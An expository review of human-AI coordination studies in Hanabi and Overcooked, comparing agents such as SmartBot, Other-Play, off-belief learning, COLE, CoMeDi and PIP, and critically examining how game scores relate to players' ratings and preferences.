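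Other-Play's hints may have been hard for people to understand. Shuffling the colours in training prevents agents from relying on any code where red means one thing and blue another. But a code in which a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card" works just as well when the colours are swapped. Hu and colleagues found this code in one of their Other-Play agents, and a person would need to watch many games to work it out.

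That agent was trained with a simpler version of the method than the agent in the 2021 experiment, which was also trained to predict which cards were playable. The example shows that Other-Play training can leave such codes in place, but it is not evidence that the agent these 29 people played with was using one.

Even a sensible hint can mislead an experienced player. Hu and colleagues noticed that their agent tended to use a colour hint either to tell its partner to save a card or to begin a message that a number hint would complete. They considered this easy to understand but not typical of experienced players. Someone used to other conventions might play the hinted card at once and lose a life, while a beginner has fewer habits to unlearn.

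Siu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the experts' low ratings. They draw on psychologist Gary Klein's account of expert decisions, in which experts recognise a situation as a familiar type and so avoid much of the work of weighing options. A partner whose moves fit none of the familiar types takes away that advantage. Good human players also usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards, and the experiment allowed neither.

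In support, the researchers point out that more experienced players scored significantly higher with SmartBot but not with Other-Play. But the correlations between experience and score are 0.25 with SmartBot and 0.19 with Other-Play, and a gap that small could easily be chance. The experts' ratings are much better evidence of a problem than their scores.

Strange moves do more harm in Hanabi than in a competitive game. MIT Lincoln Laboratory cites a famous move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Commentators first thought the move was a mistake and later called it brilliant. The move did not depend on the opponent understanding it. A Hanabi player, however, has to decide what a partner's hint means before taking the next turn, so even a clever hint fails if the partner misreads it.

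All these explanations came after the results, from players' remarks and from what the researchers knew about the agents. Allen suggested testing one of them by repeating the experiment and letting players ask the agent afterwards why it made a move. He expected a good explanation to win their trust without changing how the agent played. If it did, much of the dislike would come from not understanding the moves, but if players still disliked the agent, the moves themselves would be the more likely cause.

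### How far the result supports a gap between score and preference

Siu and colleagues did not find a difference in score, but this does not show that the scores were equal. To show that, they would have needed an *equivalence test*, which they did not run. In such a test, researchers choose in advance a difference too small to matter, such as one point per game, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger.

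The published statistics allow a rough estimate of what a test would have found. The reported effect of playing in the second set of games is 5.282 points with a t value of 2.636, which implies a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 2 points. If the comparison between agents was about as precise, its t value of 0.374 corresponds to a difference of about 0.75 points per game, with a 95% interval from about 3 points in favour of one agent to nearly 5 in favour of the other. The real interval could be narrower or wider, because the precision of each estimate depends on how the statistical model treats the other factors. But even an interval half as wide would include a difference of two points.

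If people really score a few points more with SmartBot, they may simply have preferred the more successful partner, whereas a similar advantage for Other-Play would put their preference even more at odds with the score. The four players in the table scored higher with Other-Play and still preferred SmartBot, which shows that some people can prefer the teammate they score lower with, whatever the average difference may be.

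Players' preferences may also affect the score. Players who gave up on Other-Play probably put less thought into their remaining games with it, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported that self-described experts gave up more often. If so, the score partly reflects the player's patience, and Other-Play might have scored higher with people who were willing to persevere. The low score would still be a fair measure of how the pair performed, but a poor measure of what the agent could do with a cooperative partner.

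Fukushima and colleagues summarise the finding as a preference for "rule-based agents over RL agents". But the experiment compared only one rule-based agent, SmartBot, with one reinforcement learning (RL) agent, Other-Play, so it cannot show that people prefer rule-based agents in general. The two agents also differ in their conventions, their response to hints and the kinds of mistakes they make. People might have rated a learned agent much higher if it used human conventions, or a rule-based agent much lower if it used an obscure code.

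Later researchers relied less on a single pair of agents for this comparison. The larger follow-up trial in 2025 used eight agents, and Attig and colleagues chose a learned agent that had trained by playing with their study's rule-based agent.

The sample limits the conclusions too. Two-thirds of the players counted as experts, and the experts disliked Other-Play most, so a group with more beginners would probably have shown a weaker overall preference. Siu and colleagues warn against generalising beyond Hanabi, where players depend on each other's hints much more than in most games.

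The experiment did not test whether players had goals other than points, so it offers no evidence that they did. Players judged SmartBot to be the better Hanabi player, and someone who cares only about winning would have good reason to prefer the better player. That judgement may have been wrong, or it may have been a sensible guess about how the two partnerships would develop over more than three games.

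## What predicts players' ratings of Hanabi partners

In their 2025 trial, Siu and colleagues went beyond a single pair of agents to eight with widely different habits, and looked for properties that would predict how people rated them. They wanted properties that researchers can measure by having only AI agents play with each other. A learned agent plays too many games in training for people to comment on every one, so such a measure could stand in for human opinion.

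### Eight agents and 241 players

The researchers collected publicly available Hanabi agents, had every pair play 125 games, and picked eight with a wide range of behaviour. Three followed rules: SmartBot, HolmesBot (which draws inferences about its own hand) and RandomBot (which makes random legal moves). The five learned agents were Other-Play, Any-Play (whose training resembles fictitious co-play) and three versions of an agent trained by *off-belief learning*, a method that limits how much an agent reads into its partner's moves. The trial included no agents that imitate people because their developers had not released them.

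Each player first answered questions to show that they understood the game. After four games with a bot, they rated eight statements from 1 to 7. Siu and colleagues added up six of the answers to get a *teamwork rating*. These six statements say that the player and the bot have good teamwork, that each understands the other's intentions (two statements), that the player trusts the bot to do the right thing, that the bot is predictable, and that the team would do well in a future game. The paper gives the range of the total as 0 to 35, although six seven-point answers span 36 points.

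None of these statements is about enjoying the games or wanting to play with the agent again. Players said at the end which of their two agents they preferred, but the main analysis uses the teamwork rating, which measures how well people thought the partnership worked. This is close to partner preference but not the same thing. The last statement is nearly a forecast of the score, so some correlation with the score is expected.

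During the games, players could click a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable". The researchers gave no examples of questionable moves and told players that clicking would not change how the partner played. Because pay rose with the score, a bad move by the partner could cost the player money.

RandomBot received the lowest ratings, and the off-belief agents received some of the highest, so a general dislike of learned agents cannot explain the 2021 result. People can think well of a learned agent if its play suits them.

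The off-belief agents also scored higher with people than Other-Play and Any-Play did, so in this comparison the learned agents that people rated better also earned more points with them. Scores from AI-only play did not predict this result, because Other-Play and Any-Play had scored highest with unrelated AI partners.

### How off-belief learning works

In self-play, the meaning of a hint depends on when the partner gives it, and the partner learns when to give it from what it has come to mean. This circularity lets two agents settle on almost any code. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) removes the circularity by having the agent interpret all past moves as if a fixed policy, π0, had chosen them, while planning as if everyone will follow the new policy, π1, from now on.

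Suppose π0 chooses moves at random, and the partner points out a green card. A random player's hint doesn't depend on whether the card is playable, so the agent learns only that the card is green. The agent still expects its partner to use such facts well in later turns, so it learns to give helpful hints. Hu and colleagues call this play *grounded* because it relies on what the hints literally reveal.

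To value a position, the agent averages over the hidden cards it might be facing:

V(π0→π1 | what the player has seen) = average of V(π1 | full state of the game)

The average weights each possible state by its probability if π0 had made all the earlier moves. V(π1 | full state) is the team's expected points from that state if everyone follows π1. The policy then favours the moves with the highest values, with a small, fixed amount of randomness. Hu and colleagues prove that each π0 leads to exactly one π1. Agents from separate training runs should therefore play alike, apart from training errors.

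A small game shows the difference between self-play and off-belief learning. Alice can see whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Either player can also quit for a small reward. Agents in self-play learn a code, such as "light on means dog", and score 10. But some training runs produce the opposite code, and when the researchers mixed agents from different runs, about half the pairs scored 10 and the rest lost 10. The off-belief agents ignored the light, since it would mean nothing if Alice acted at random, and removed the barrier instead. They scored 5 with every partner trained by the same method.

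Researchers can repeat the process, using the first agent's policy as the new π0. The resulting level 2 agent plays as if its partner has been choosing sensible moves and sharing useful facts. Each later level builds on the one before it. In Hanabi, level 1 averaged 20.9 points with a copy of itself and level 4 averaged 24.1. When Hu and colleagues paired their agents with a program trained to imitate people's online games, Other-Play averaged 8.6 points, level 1 averaged 13.6 and level 4 averaged 16.8. They predicted that off-belief agents would also do much better than Other-Play with real people, and the 2025 trial, which used levels 1, 2 and 4, supports that prediction.

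The higher levels do use conventions. Fukushima and colleagues calculated how often these agents' plays should fail if hints carried only their literal meaning. For level 1, the expected failure rate was 7.8%, close to the actual rate of 6.3%. For level 4, it was 22.3%, but only 2.5% of plays failed, so the agent was inferring much more from its partner's moves than their literal information. Its conventions build step by step on the literal meaning of hints, which may be why people could work with them, though the trial did not test this.

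### SmartBot and Other-Play again

SmartBot and Other-Play received similar teamwork ratings in 2025. In an earlier experiment by Siu and colleagues, the two had similar game scores, but players thought much better of SmartBot than of Other-Play. Siu and colleagues nevertheless describe the 2025 result as largely in line with that experiment.

One possible reason is that the players in 2025 were less experienced. In the 2021 experiment by Siu and colleagues, 66% of the players were experts (6 or 7 out of 7 for experience), and only the experts rated Other-Play much lower than SmartBot. In 2025, 93 of the 241 players (39%) rated their familiarity with the game at 4 or above, so at most 39% rated it at 6 or 7.

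If experts disliked Other-Play as much in 2025 as in 2021, and everyone else again rated the two agents alike, the average gap in ratings would fall from 0.66 times the experts' gap to at most 0.39 times, a drop of at least 40%. The gap would vanish only if hardly any of the 93 players were experts. The mix of players could therefore explain much of the change, but probably not all of it. The 2025 analysis does not split the ratings by experience, although Siu and colleagues suggest that future work should.

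The trial's design could also have hidden a difference. In 2021 everyone played with both agents, and their preference for SmartBot was clearest when they compared the two directly. In 2025 most people who rated SmartBot never played with Other-Play, so the comparison is mainly between different people, who may use the scale differently. Other-Play also joined the trial late and had the fewest players. With 482 ratings spread over eight agents, an average of about 60 each, the trial could miss a moderate gap between any two.

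### Measures taken from games between AI agents

Siu and colleagues measured cross-play both among agents that learned by the same method and with unrelated agents. Suppose an agent scores 24 with a copy of itself, 22 with an agent from a separate run of the same training, and 18, 12 and 3 with three unrelated agents. Its cross-play score with unrelated agents is (18 + 12 + 3) / 3 = 11. Replacing the weakest partner with another that scores 18 would raise this to 16 without any change in the agent. The choice of partners may have similarly raised Other-Play's score, because the pool included several learned agents that share parts of its design.

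*Action entropy* measures how varied an agent's moves are, regardless of how good they are. A player in two-player Hanabi has 20 possible actions: playing or discarding any of five cards, and hinting any of five colours or five numbers. If p is the share of turns on which the agent takes a given action, the entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over the 20 actions. An agent that always discards its first card has an entropy of 0. One that uses four actions equally often has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms, and one that uses all 20 equally often has about 3.00.

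*Instantaneous coordination* measures how much one player's move reveals about the partner's next move. For example, a player might hint half the time and discard half the time. If the partner always plays a card after a hint and always hints after a discard, the first move determines the second, and the measure equals log 2, or 0.69. If the partner follows this pattern only 80% of the time after each kind of move, it falls to 0.19. If the partner's moves are unrelated to the player's, it is 0. Siu and colleagues expected people to like a middling value best, since players who only react to the last move cannot be planning very far ahead.

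A *dominated move* is worse than some other available move, whatever the other players do. The researchers looked only one turn ahead, because people can follow only a few moves. If the red stack has reached 2 and the agent knows from hints that it holds the red 3, discarding that card is a dominated move, because playing it would earn a point at once. Playing a card that the agent knows won't fit is also a dominated move, for instance a blue 2 when the blue stack has reached 4.

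Siu and colleagues report the following averages from AI-only play. The last column shows the share of turns on which an agent discarded a card it knew was playable.

| Agent | Self-play score | Cross-play score, unrelated agents | Action entropy | Instantaneous coordination | Playable cards discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 1 | 21.3 | 12.5 | 2.76 | 0.16 | 0.1% |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 14.8 | 2.82 | 0.27 | 0.1% |
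| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.2 | 13.5 | 2.80 | 0.33 | 0.0% |
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 16.4 | 2.74 | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| SmartBot | 23.3 | 10.4 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.4% |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 16.1 | 2.65 | 0.44 | 0.2% |
| HolmesBot | 20.7 | 6.2 | 2.56 | 0.45 | 0.5% |
| RandomBot | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.91 | 0.02 | 4.1% |

### Correlations with the teamwork rating

RandomBot is so unlike the others that Siu and colleagues calculated every correlation with and without it.

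| Measure | Correlation with RandomBot | Correlation without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the human and the AI together | 0.350 | 0.203 |
| Self-play score | 0.447 | 0.168 |
| Cross-play score, same method (learned agents only) | – | 0.234 |
| Cross-play score, unrelated agents | 0.370 | 0.047 (not significant) |
| Action entropy | −0.086 (not significant) | 0.301 |
| Instantaneous coordination (curved fit) | 0.517 | 0.332 |
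| Playable cards discarded | −0.447 | −0.200 |

The left-hand column mostly shows that people can tell a random partner from a competent one. RandomBot loses quickly with anybody, so nearly any measure of skill separates it from the rest and appears to predict ratings. The right-hand column is more useful to someone choosing between agents that can all play. In that column, cross-play with unrelated agents barely predicts ratings. Cross-play within one method, which Hu and colleagues treat as the target of zero-shot coordination, predicts them somewhat better, but the correlation is still weak.

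The relationship between action entropy and players' ratings reverses when RandomBot is excluded. RandomBot has the most varied moves and the worst ratings, but among the other agents, more varied moves go with better ratings.

The human–AI score predicts the rating, though weakly. With RandomBot excluded, a player's score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings (0.203 squared), and a game score ten points higher is associated with a teamwork rating about two points higher. With RandomBot included, those figures rise to 12% and nearly four points. Causation could run both ways, as in 2021, since people who think well of a partner may try harder and so score higher.

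An agent's average score with other AI agents can predict its ratings better than the score it reached with the people who rated it, which Siu and colleagues find surprising. But the two correlations are hard to compare. The AI-only score is averaged over many games and is the same for everyone who played with that agent. The human–AI score comes from one person's three games, so luck in the cards weakens its correlation with ratings, even if people care a great deal about how well a partner plays. When RandomBot is excluded, the self-play score also becomes a worse predictor than the human–AI score (0.168 against 0.203).

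A fairer comparison would check whether each agent's average score with people predicts its average rating better than the AI-only measures do. The off-belief agents scored well with people and were rated well, which suggests that this score might predict ratings quite well.

For the same reason, the low correlations of the AI-only measures may understate how well they predict an agent's average rating. People who play with the same agent rate it differently, and a measure that describes only the agent cannot account for those differences. If differences between agents made up 15% of the variation in ratings, a measure that predicted every agent's average perfectly would still have a correlation of only √0.15, or about 0.39, with individual ratings. A measure with a correlation of 0.33 could therefore rank agents well but be a poor predictor of whether a particular person will like one of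 them.

### Hundreds of ratings, eight agents

The small number of agents is the more serious problem. Most of the correlations in the right-hand column have very small p-values because the analysis treats hundreds of ratings as separate evidence. For a measure that takes one value per agent, 60 more people playing with Other-Play would improve the estimate of Other-Play's rating but add no information about ratings at other values of the measure. Without RandomBot there are seven agents, and a correlation across seven averages has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Siu and colleagues set a stricter threshold because they ran 18 tests, and under that threshold the correlation would have to exceed about 0.93.

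The seven agents are not independent examples either. Three of them, the off-belief agents, come from the same training method, and the table shows how much the results depend on them. If RandomBot is left out, these three have the highest action entropies and the lowest values of instantaneous coordination. The other four follow in the same order on both measures: Other-Play, SmartBot, Any-Play, HolmesBot. Two more of the paper's measures, the variety of responses to a partner's moves and how far moves depend on the state of the game, give nearly the same ranking.

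So four of the information measures rank the agents in nearly the same order, with the off-belief agents at one end. People may like varied moves, or they may like some other feature of off-belief learning that accompanies varied moves, such as hints that mean what they appear to mean. Siu and colleagues tried to separate the measures' effects by analysing them together, but the measures were too strongly correlated to give stable results.

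The researchers also fitted an upside-down parabola to instantaneous coordination and straight lines to all the other measures. They had a reason to expect a peak, but a parabola is more flexible than a line and can fit a handful of agents more closely. That flexibility probably explains part of instantaneous coordination's lead over the other measures.

Changing one behavior of a single agent while keeping the rest of its play the same, or testing many more agents, would give better evidence. The trial also needs new agents to check whether a formula fitted to these eight can predict ratings that were not used to fit it.

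### What a bad discard costs

Excluding RandomBot, Siu and colleagues calculate that a rise of one percentage point in discards of cards the agent knows are playable goes with a drop of 9 points in the teamwork rating, about a quarter of the scale.

None of the seven agents discarded playable cards on more than 0.5% of turns, so one percentage point is twice the range they covered. Within that range, the line predicts a difference of at most 4.5 points. RandomBot made these discards on 4.1% of its turns, so extending the line would put it 37 points below an agent that never made them, which is impossible on a scale about 35 points long. When the researchers included RandomBot, the estimated drop in rating shrank to about 2.5 points per percentage point.

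The frequencies also come from games between AI agents. A person's unfamiliar play may lead an agent into situations where it makes more mistakes, and the person sees those mistakes.

The button gives more direct evidence. The agent knew the card was unplayable in 43% of the clicks that followed a play, and knew it was playable in 13% of the clicks that followed a discard. In AI-only games, no agent knowingly played an unplayable card on more than about 1.2% of its turns, so these plays appear to attract far more than their share of complaints. Confirming this would require knowing how often they happened in the human games without anyone clicking. The remaining clicks, more than half of those after plays and most of those after discards, were for moves this definition does not cover.

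With RandomBot excluded, how often an agent played unplayable cards was not significantly correlated with its rating (correlation 0.058). Siu and colleagues suggest that such plays may help explain the low ratings of Other-Play and Any-Play, which made them on 1.2% of turns, but levels 2 and 4 of the off-belief agent made them on 1.0% of turns and were among the best rated.

Players who care only about points could still react strongly to a partner's obvious blunders, because these waste points or lives. A player may also learn more about a partner's skill from one obvious blunder than from the final score, which depends partly on the deck.

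### Using the measures in training

Siu and colleagues hope their results will help designers build a reward that combines the score with measures of variety, coordination and dominated moves. The correlations alone are a poor guide to how to weight these measures. An agent rewarded for action entropy could increase its reward by moving at random, and RandomBot already has the highest entropy of all the agents. The researchers expect that people would want a repetitive partner in some other tasks, such as factory work, and that the best level of instantaneous coordination would vary by setting. They doubt that a single general-purpose reward exists.

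Dominated moves are a more promising target because the reason for disliking them is clear and designers can block them directly. The same team proposed a filter in 2021 to stop learned agents from making obvious mistakes. But most of these agents seldom discard playable cards in AI-only games, so the filter's benefit would depend on how often they discard them when playing with people.

A Hanabi trial by Attig and colleagues comes closest to a follow-up. They expected their learned agent to get low ratings, partly because earlier research had found that people dislike dominated moves. Their 94 players rated how cooperative each partner seemed on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 4.1 for human partners, 3.7 for a rule-based agent called Piers, and 2.4 for a learned agent called Rainbow. These ratings fit the prediction, but Rainbow was trained only with Piers, and agents with a single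 training partner tend to make more mistakes and lose more games with anyone else, so low scores could explain its ratings just as well. The trial is not a replication, because it used different agents and did not test the correlations from 2025.

Fukushima and colleagues argue for measuring agents in games with people instead of relying on AI-only play. They analyzed the games from Eger and colleagues' trial, looking at cases where a person's next move after a hint was to play a card. The play failed 31% of the time if the hint came from Outer and about 8% of the time if it came from Intentional or Full. This failure rate is a fairly direct measure of whether people can use an agent's hints, and it might predict ratings better than entropy does, but their analysis did not include ratings.

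Designers do not yet seem to be training agents on the 2025 measures. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) evaluates its training method mainly by score, and uses questionnaires on fluency, trust, satisfaction and the balance of work to check that higher scores do not come with a lower opinion of the agent. Scores and opinions can also improve together. In the trial reported in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, the highest-scoring of three agents was the first choice of 48 of the 66 players.

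## Whether ratings follow the score in Overcooked

In most Overcooked trials that report both measures, the agent that scores highest with people is also the one they like best. The 2021 Hanabi experiment, by contrast, found a strong preference without a clear difference in score. The agreement in Overcooked may be largely due to the choice of agents. Most of the trials compare a new agent with clearly weaker ones, and a far more competent partner will usually please both a player who wants points and a player who wants an easy time. Agents with similar scores make a better test, but these trials include only a few such pairs.

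### Fictitious co-play and its rivals

In 2021, Strouse and colleagues compared their fictitious co-play agent with a self-play agent and three others:

- **Population play:** one of 32 agents that trained by playing with each other.
- **Human-model play:** an agent that trained with a program imitating recorded human games, a method from Carroll and colleagues' 2019 work.
- **Experts only:** an agent with the same training as fictitious co-play, except that all its partners were fully trained.

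Each of the 114 players played four games in each of five kitchens and compared partners on a five-point scale after every second game. Both games in a comparison took place in the same kitchen, so differences in kitchen difficulty could not favor one partner. Players earned 10 cents per soup. The average bonus was $6.74, which works out to about 67 soups over 20 games, or between three and four per one-minute game.

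Teams with the fictitious co-play agent served significantly more soups than teams with any of the four other agents, and players preferred it to each of them. The table gives the t value of each difference, its size in standard errors.

| Comparison | Soups served (t) | Preference (t) |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play over self-play | 12.3 | 4.9 |
| Fictitious co-play over population play | 8.2 | 2.5 |
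| Fictitious co-play over human-model play | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| Fictitious co-play over experts only | 14.4 | 3.0 |
| Human-model play over population play | about 0.4 | 3.1 |

The preference values are smaller partly because they rest on less data. Each agent played about 456 games, but players compared each pair of agents only about 114 times. Even so, the lead over human-model play was large when measured in soups but only just significant when measured by preference (p = 0.047).

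The bottom row compares human-model play with population play. Strouse and colleagues report no significant difference in soups between them. The 0.4 is 8.2 minus 7.8, a reasonable calculation because every agent played about the same number of games. With a margin of two standard errors either way, any real difference between these two agents is probably less than a third of fictitious co-play's lead over them. This is much stronger evidence of a tie than the 2021 Hanabi experiment provides. Yet players preferred the human-model agent to the population-play agent (p = 0.003).

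One possible reason is how the agents behave around a person who is standing still. Strouse and colleagues found that people spend little of the game moving. An agent encounters this behaviour in training if its partners include human models or beginners, but not if they are all skilled agents. One player wrote that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". If the population-play agent got stuck more often, people would have had good reason to dislike it. But getting stuck also means fewer soups, so the human-model agent must then have lost about as many soups in some other way that bothered people less.

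The results by kitchen fit this explanation. The fictitious co-play agent scored as well as or better than its rivals in every kitchen, but in two of them, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, players sometimes preferred another agent. In both, the cooks work in separate rooms and cannot bump into each other, so an agent that is good at moving around people has less chance to please them. Strouse and colleagues do not test this explanation, and the preferences for each kitchen come from few answers.

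### A predictable partner in Coordination Ring

*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known apparent exception. Its agent, COLE, trains mostly with the partners in its pool that other agents work with worst. Each of 130 students played ten one-minute games, one with COLE and one with a rival in each of five kitchens. The rival was trained with one of four methods: self-play, fictitious co-play, population-based training (PBT) or maximum entropy population (MEP), which rewards an agent's training partners for behaving in varied ways. Students earned a bonus of 5 yuan for each kitchen in which they reached a target score.

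After each game, students rated three statements from 1 to 7: that they and the agent had good teamwork, that the agent was contributing to the team's success, and that they understood its intentions. At the end they compared the two agents directly. The table shows the average answers, rescaled so that 1 is the strongest possible preference for COLE and 0.5 is no preference.

| Question | Against self-play | Against PBT | Against fictitious co-play | Against MEP |
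|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent did you prefer playing with? | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Which agent cooperates more fluently? | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Which agent did you understand better? | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

Each value is an average of graded answers, so 0.88 could mean that nearly everyone leaned towards COLE, or that most people strongly preferred it while a few preferred the rival. Li and colleagues, however, read a value above 0.8 as a probability of more than 80% that players expect COLE to do better.

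In three kitchens (Forced Coordination, Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages), COLE had both the highest score and the highest ratings. In Cramped Room, every agent except self-play did about equally well on both, probably because players there can score well with little cooperation.

In Coordination Ring, a small loop where cooks easily get in each other's way, students rated MEP slightly above COLE. After watching the games, Li and colleagues attributed this to MEP always moving counterclockwise, which made it easy for people to plan their own routes. COLE changed its route to suit the situation, which led to more conflicts. Li and colleagues call the higher ratings for MEP a misconception. In their view, students thought they understood MEP better and that it contributed more only because its strategy was fixed and easy to adapt to.

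That judgement seems unfair to the students. MEP also scored slightly higher than COLE with people in this kitchen, so the ratings and the score agreed. A partner who is easy to plan around saves time, so students who credited MEP with contributing to the team were arguably right.

The ratings conflicted with the scores from AI-only play. When Li and colleagues paired the agents with other trained agents in Coordination Ring, COLE averaged 166 points and MEP 125. People can notice a fixed route and adjust to it within a game, while many AI partners cannot. AI-only scores therefore put the two agents in the wrong order for people, but this does not show that people preferred a partner they scored lower with. The evidence is thin, since only about a quarter of the students, or roughly 32, played with MEP, and Li and colleagues describe the gaps as slight.

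### Trials with a clear winner

Other trials leave little doubt about which agent is best on either measure. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) had 25 people play with four agents in Coordination Ring. Their own agent, CoMeDi, learns from a set of partners with deliberately different conventions. They build the set by rewarding each new partner for scoring well with itself and badly with the earlier ones.

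This reward can teach a partner to make a secret signal, such as leaving a plate in an odd place, and then sabotage the game if nobody answers it. CoMeDi discourages sabotage with practice games that may switch without warning to ordinary self-play, where sabotage loses points. The trial also included an agent trained without this safeguard, an agent from a method that rewards varied moves, and a self-play agent.

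| Agent | Average score with people |
|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 |
| Without the safeguard | 2.48 |
| Varied moves | 2.24 |
| Self-play | 2.08 |

People who played with an expert human partner averaged 3.25. CoMeDi scored almost 50% higher than the next agent and also came first on every survey question. Players complained about losing time with the two lowest-scoring agents, which they said often blocked them or stood around the onions doing nothing. Players would hardly need a reason beyond the score to prefer CoMeDi.

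*Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette et al., 2025) reports the same agreement between score and ratings for a two-part agent. A manager picks the next job, such as fetching a dish, and a worker carries it out. Each person played 80-second games with two agents in every kitchen. Teams with the two-part agent scored over 18.3% more than teams with the baselines, and people significantly preferred it and found it more fluent, trustworthy and cooperative. The researchers expected the design to make the agent both more efficient and easier to understand, so the trial cannot show whether players liked it for its score or its clarity.

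In a November 2026 trial, Zhang and colleagues asked more specific questions. Their agent, CECP, trains with many partners across many computer-generated kitchens. Each of 73 people played one game with CECP and one with each of five rivals: fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi, an agent called PACE that learns to identify its partner, and CEC, which trains by self-play in many kitchens. About half the people played in the Coordination Ring kitchen and the rest in Counter Circuit. CECP had never trained in either kitchen, but every rival except CEC had trained specifically for them.

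CECP scored significantly higher than all five rivals across the two kitchens. Players also rated it the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. The survey's other four statements covered consistency, human-likeness, enjoyment and overall coordination. The enjoyment statement, "Overall, I enjoyed playing with the agent", comes closest to partner preference, but Zhang and colleagues do not single out that result. Their conclusion is therefore mainly about how the agent behaved, and players may like an agent's behaviour without wanting to play with it again.

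Players in this trial each received $11 regardless of score, while Strouse and colleagues paid players per soup. Players also judged the top-scoring AI teammate best under both arrangements, so payment for points is probably not the only reason scores and players' judgments agree.

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) also report in *CooT* that people preferred the new agent, which adjusts to a partner by consulting a record of their recent games together. However, the score advantage they emphasise comes from games with AI partners. Comparing those scores with people's opinions cannot show whether people like the partners they score well with, and the MEP result is a good reason not to assume that scores with AI partners agree with scores with people.

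### A large lead and a small one in the same trial

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, from October 2026, includes an easy comparison and a close one. Its 66 players made burritos in a game similar to Overcooked, but each cook saw only the part of the kitchen around them. Each player played one two-minute game with each of three agents. The new agent, PIP, estimates where its partner is and what they will do next, even when the partner is out of sight. GAMMA, from *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), trains with partners produced by a generative model. GOAT uses the same kind of model but searches for the partners it handles worst.

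| Agent | Average score | First choice | Overall rating (1–7) | Predictability rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | 476 | 48 players (72.7%) | 5.27 | 4.83 |
| GOAT | 370 | 8 players (12.1%) | 3.18 | 3.11 |
| GAMMA | 356 | 10 players (15.2%) | 3.45 | 3.33 |

PIP came first on every measure. Of the other two agents, GOAT scored about 15 points more than GAMMA, but players rated GOAT lower in all six survey categories, and slightly fewer made it their first choice.

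This is the closest these trials come to showing that people prefer a lower-scoring partner, and the evidence is weak. The published tests compare PIP with each rival but do not compare the rivals with each other. The standard errors of the two averages are 18 and 20 points, so a gap of 15 could easily be chance. A difference of two first choices among 66 people means very little. All six ratings favor the same partner, but the same people gave them after the same game, so they are not six separate pieces of evidence.

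A large lead in game score is a weak test of whether ratings follow the score. PIP beat GOAT by 106 game points and by 2.09 points in the overall rating, or about 0.02 rating points per game point. GOAT also outscored GAMMA, and at that rate its rating should have been 0.29 higher. It was 0.27 lower, a shift of 0.56, which would have been too small to reverse PIP's lead over GOAT.

If the whole shift reflects a real dislike of something about GOAT, such as less predictable movement, the same dislike of PIP would have cut its lead over GOAT from about 2.1 rating points to 1.5, and PIP would still have come first. An influence on preference can therefore be strong enough to reverse a close ranking without changing the order when one agent is far ahead. Such influences can't be ruled out when a trial's only reported result is that the best scorer was also the favourite.

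Averages by agent also hide differences between people. Eighteen players did not rank PIP first. They may have scored less with it than other players did, or scored more with it and still preferred another partner. Comparing each player's three scores with their ranking would show which was true for each of them.

### Blocking and predictable movement

Blocking is the most common complaint in these trials, and it helps explain why score and preference usually agree. A partner who stands in the way annoys the player and means the team delivers fewer soups. Training that reduces blocking should therefore improve both measures, even if players do not care about the score. Score and preference agree less in Hanabi, where some players scored well with Other-Play but still preferred SmartBot.

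Overcooked players can also usually see what went wrong, which is harder in Hanabi. If a partner leaves a finished soup in the pot, the player can see both the mistake and its effect.

Predictable movement has a less certain effect. MEP's fixed route seems to have helped people in Coordination Ring, but a fixed habit can be a nuisance if the agent cannot cope when its partner departs from it. In the trial by Sarkar and colleagues, 20 of the 25 players followed the self-play agent's convention more often than any other in CoMeDi's set, yet the self-play agent still scored worst. No player followed a single convention all the time, which is a problem for an agent that has practised only with itself. An AI teammate may need to be both predictable and able to adapt.

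None of these trials changed how predictable an agent was while keeping the rest of its play the same. MEP and COLE differ in many ways besides their routes, so the explanation for MEP's ratings is only a plausible reading of the recordings.

The trials also gave players few chances to want anything other than a high score. Most of the kitchens offered only one kind of soup, so players could not act on a preference for tomatoes over onions, the example Yu and colleagues give. If score and preference agree in such a kitchen, that does not show they would agree where players can choose what to cook.

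### Researchers testing their own agents

In each of these trials, the researchers' own agent came first overall. Part of the reason is real progress, since later methods build on earlier ones. But researchers also choose the rivals, the kitchens and the questions, and they usually know their own method best. They may also be less likely to publish a trial that their agent lost.

The same method can do well in one trial and badly in another. Fictitious co-play was the favourite in 2021. Two years later, students preferred COLE to fictitious co-play almost as strongly as they preferred COLE to plain self-play. CoMeDi outscored expert human partners in its own trial, then lost to CECP in the 2026 trial, which used the same kitchen and a second one.

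Agents trained with the same named method can also differ between trials. Strouse and colleagues trained fictitious co-play with a pool of 32 partners, while Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues used eight for their version. In the 2021 tests with a model of a human player, reducing the pool from 32 to eight lowered the average from 10.6 soups to 9.1. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues gave one version of their own agent the same eight partners, so the comparison within their trial is reasonable, but it does not show that their agent would beat the original. Similarly, the October 2026 trial used versions of GAMMA and GOAT retrained to work with a restricted view of the kitchen, the condition that PIP was designed for.

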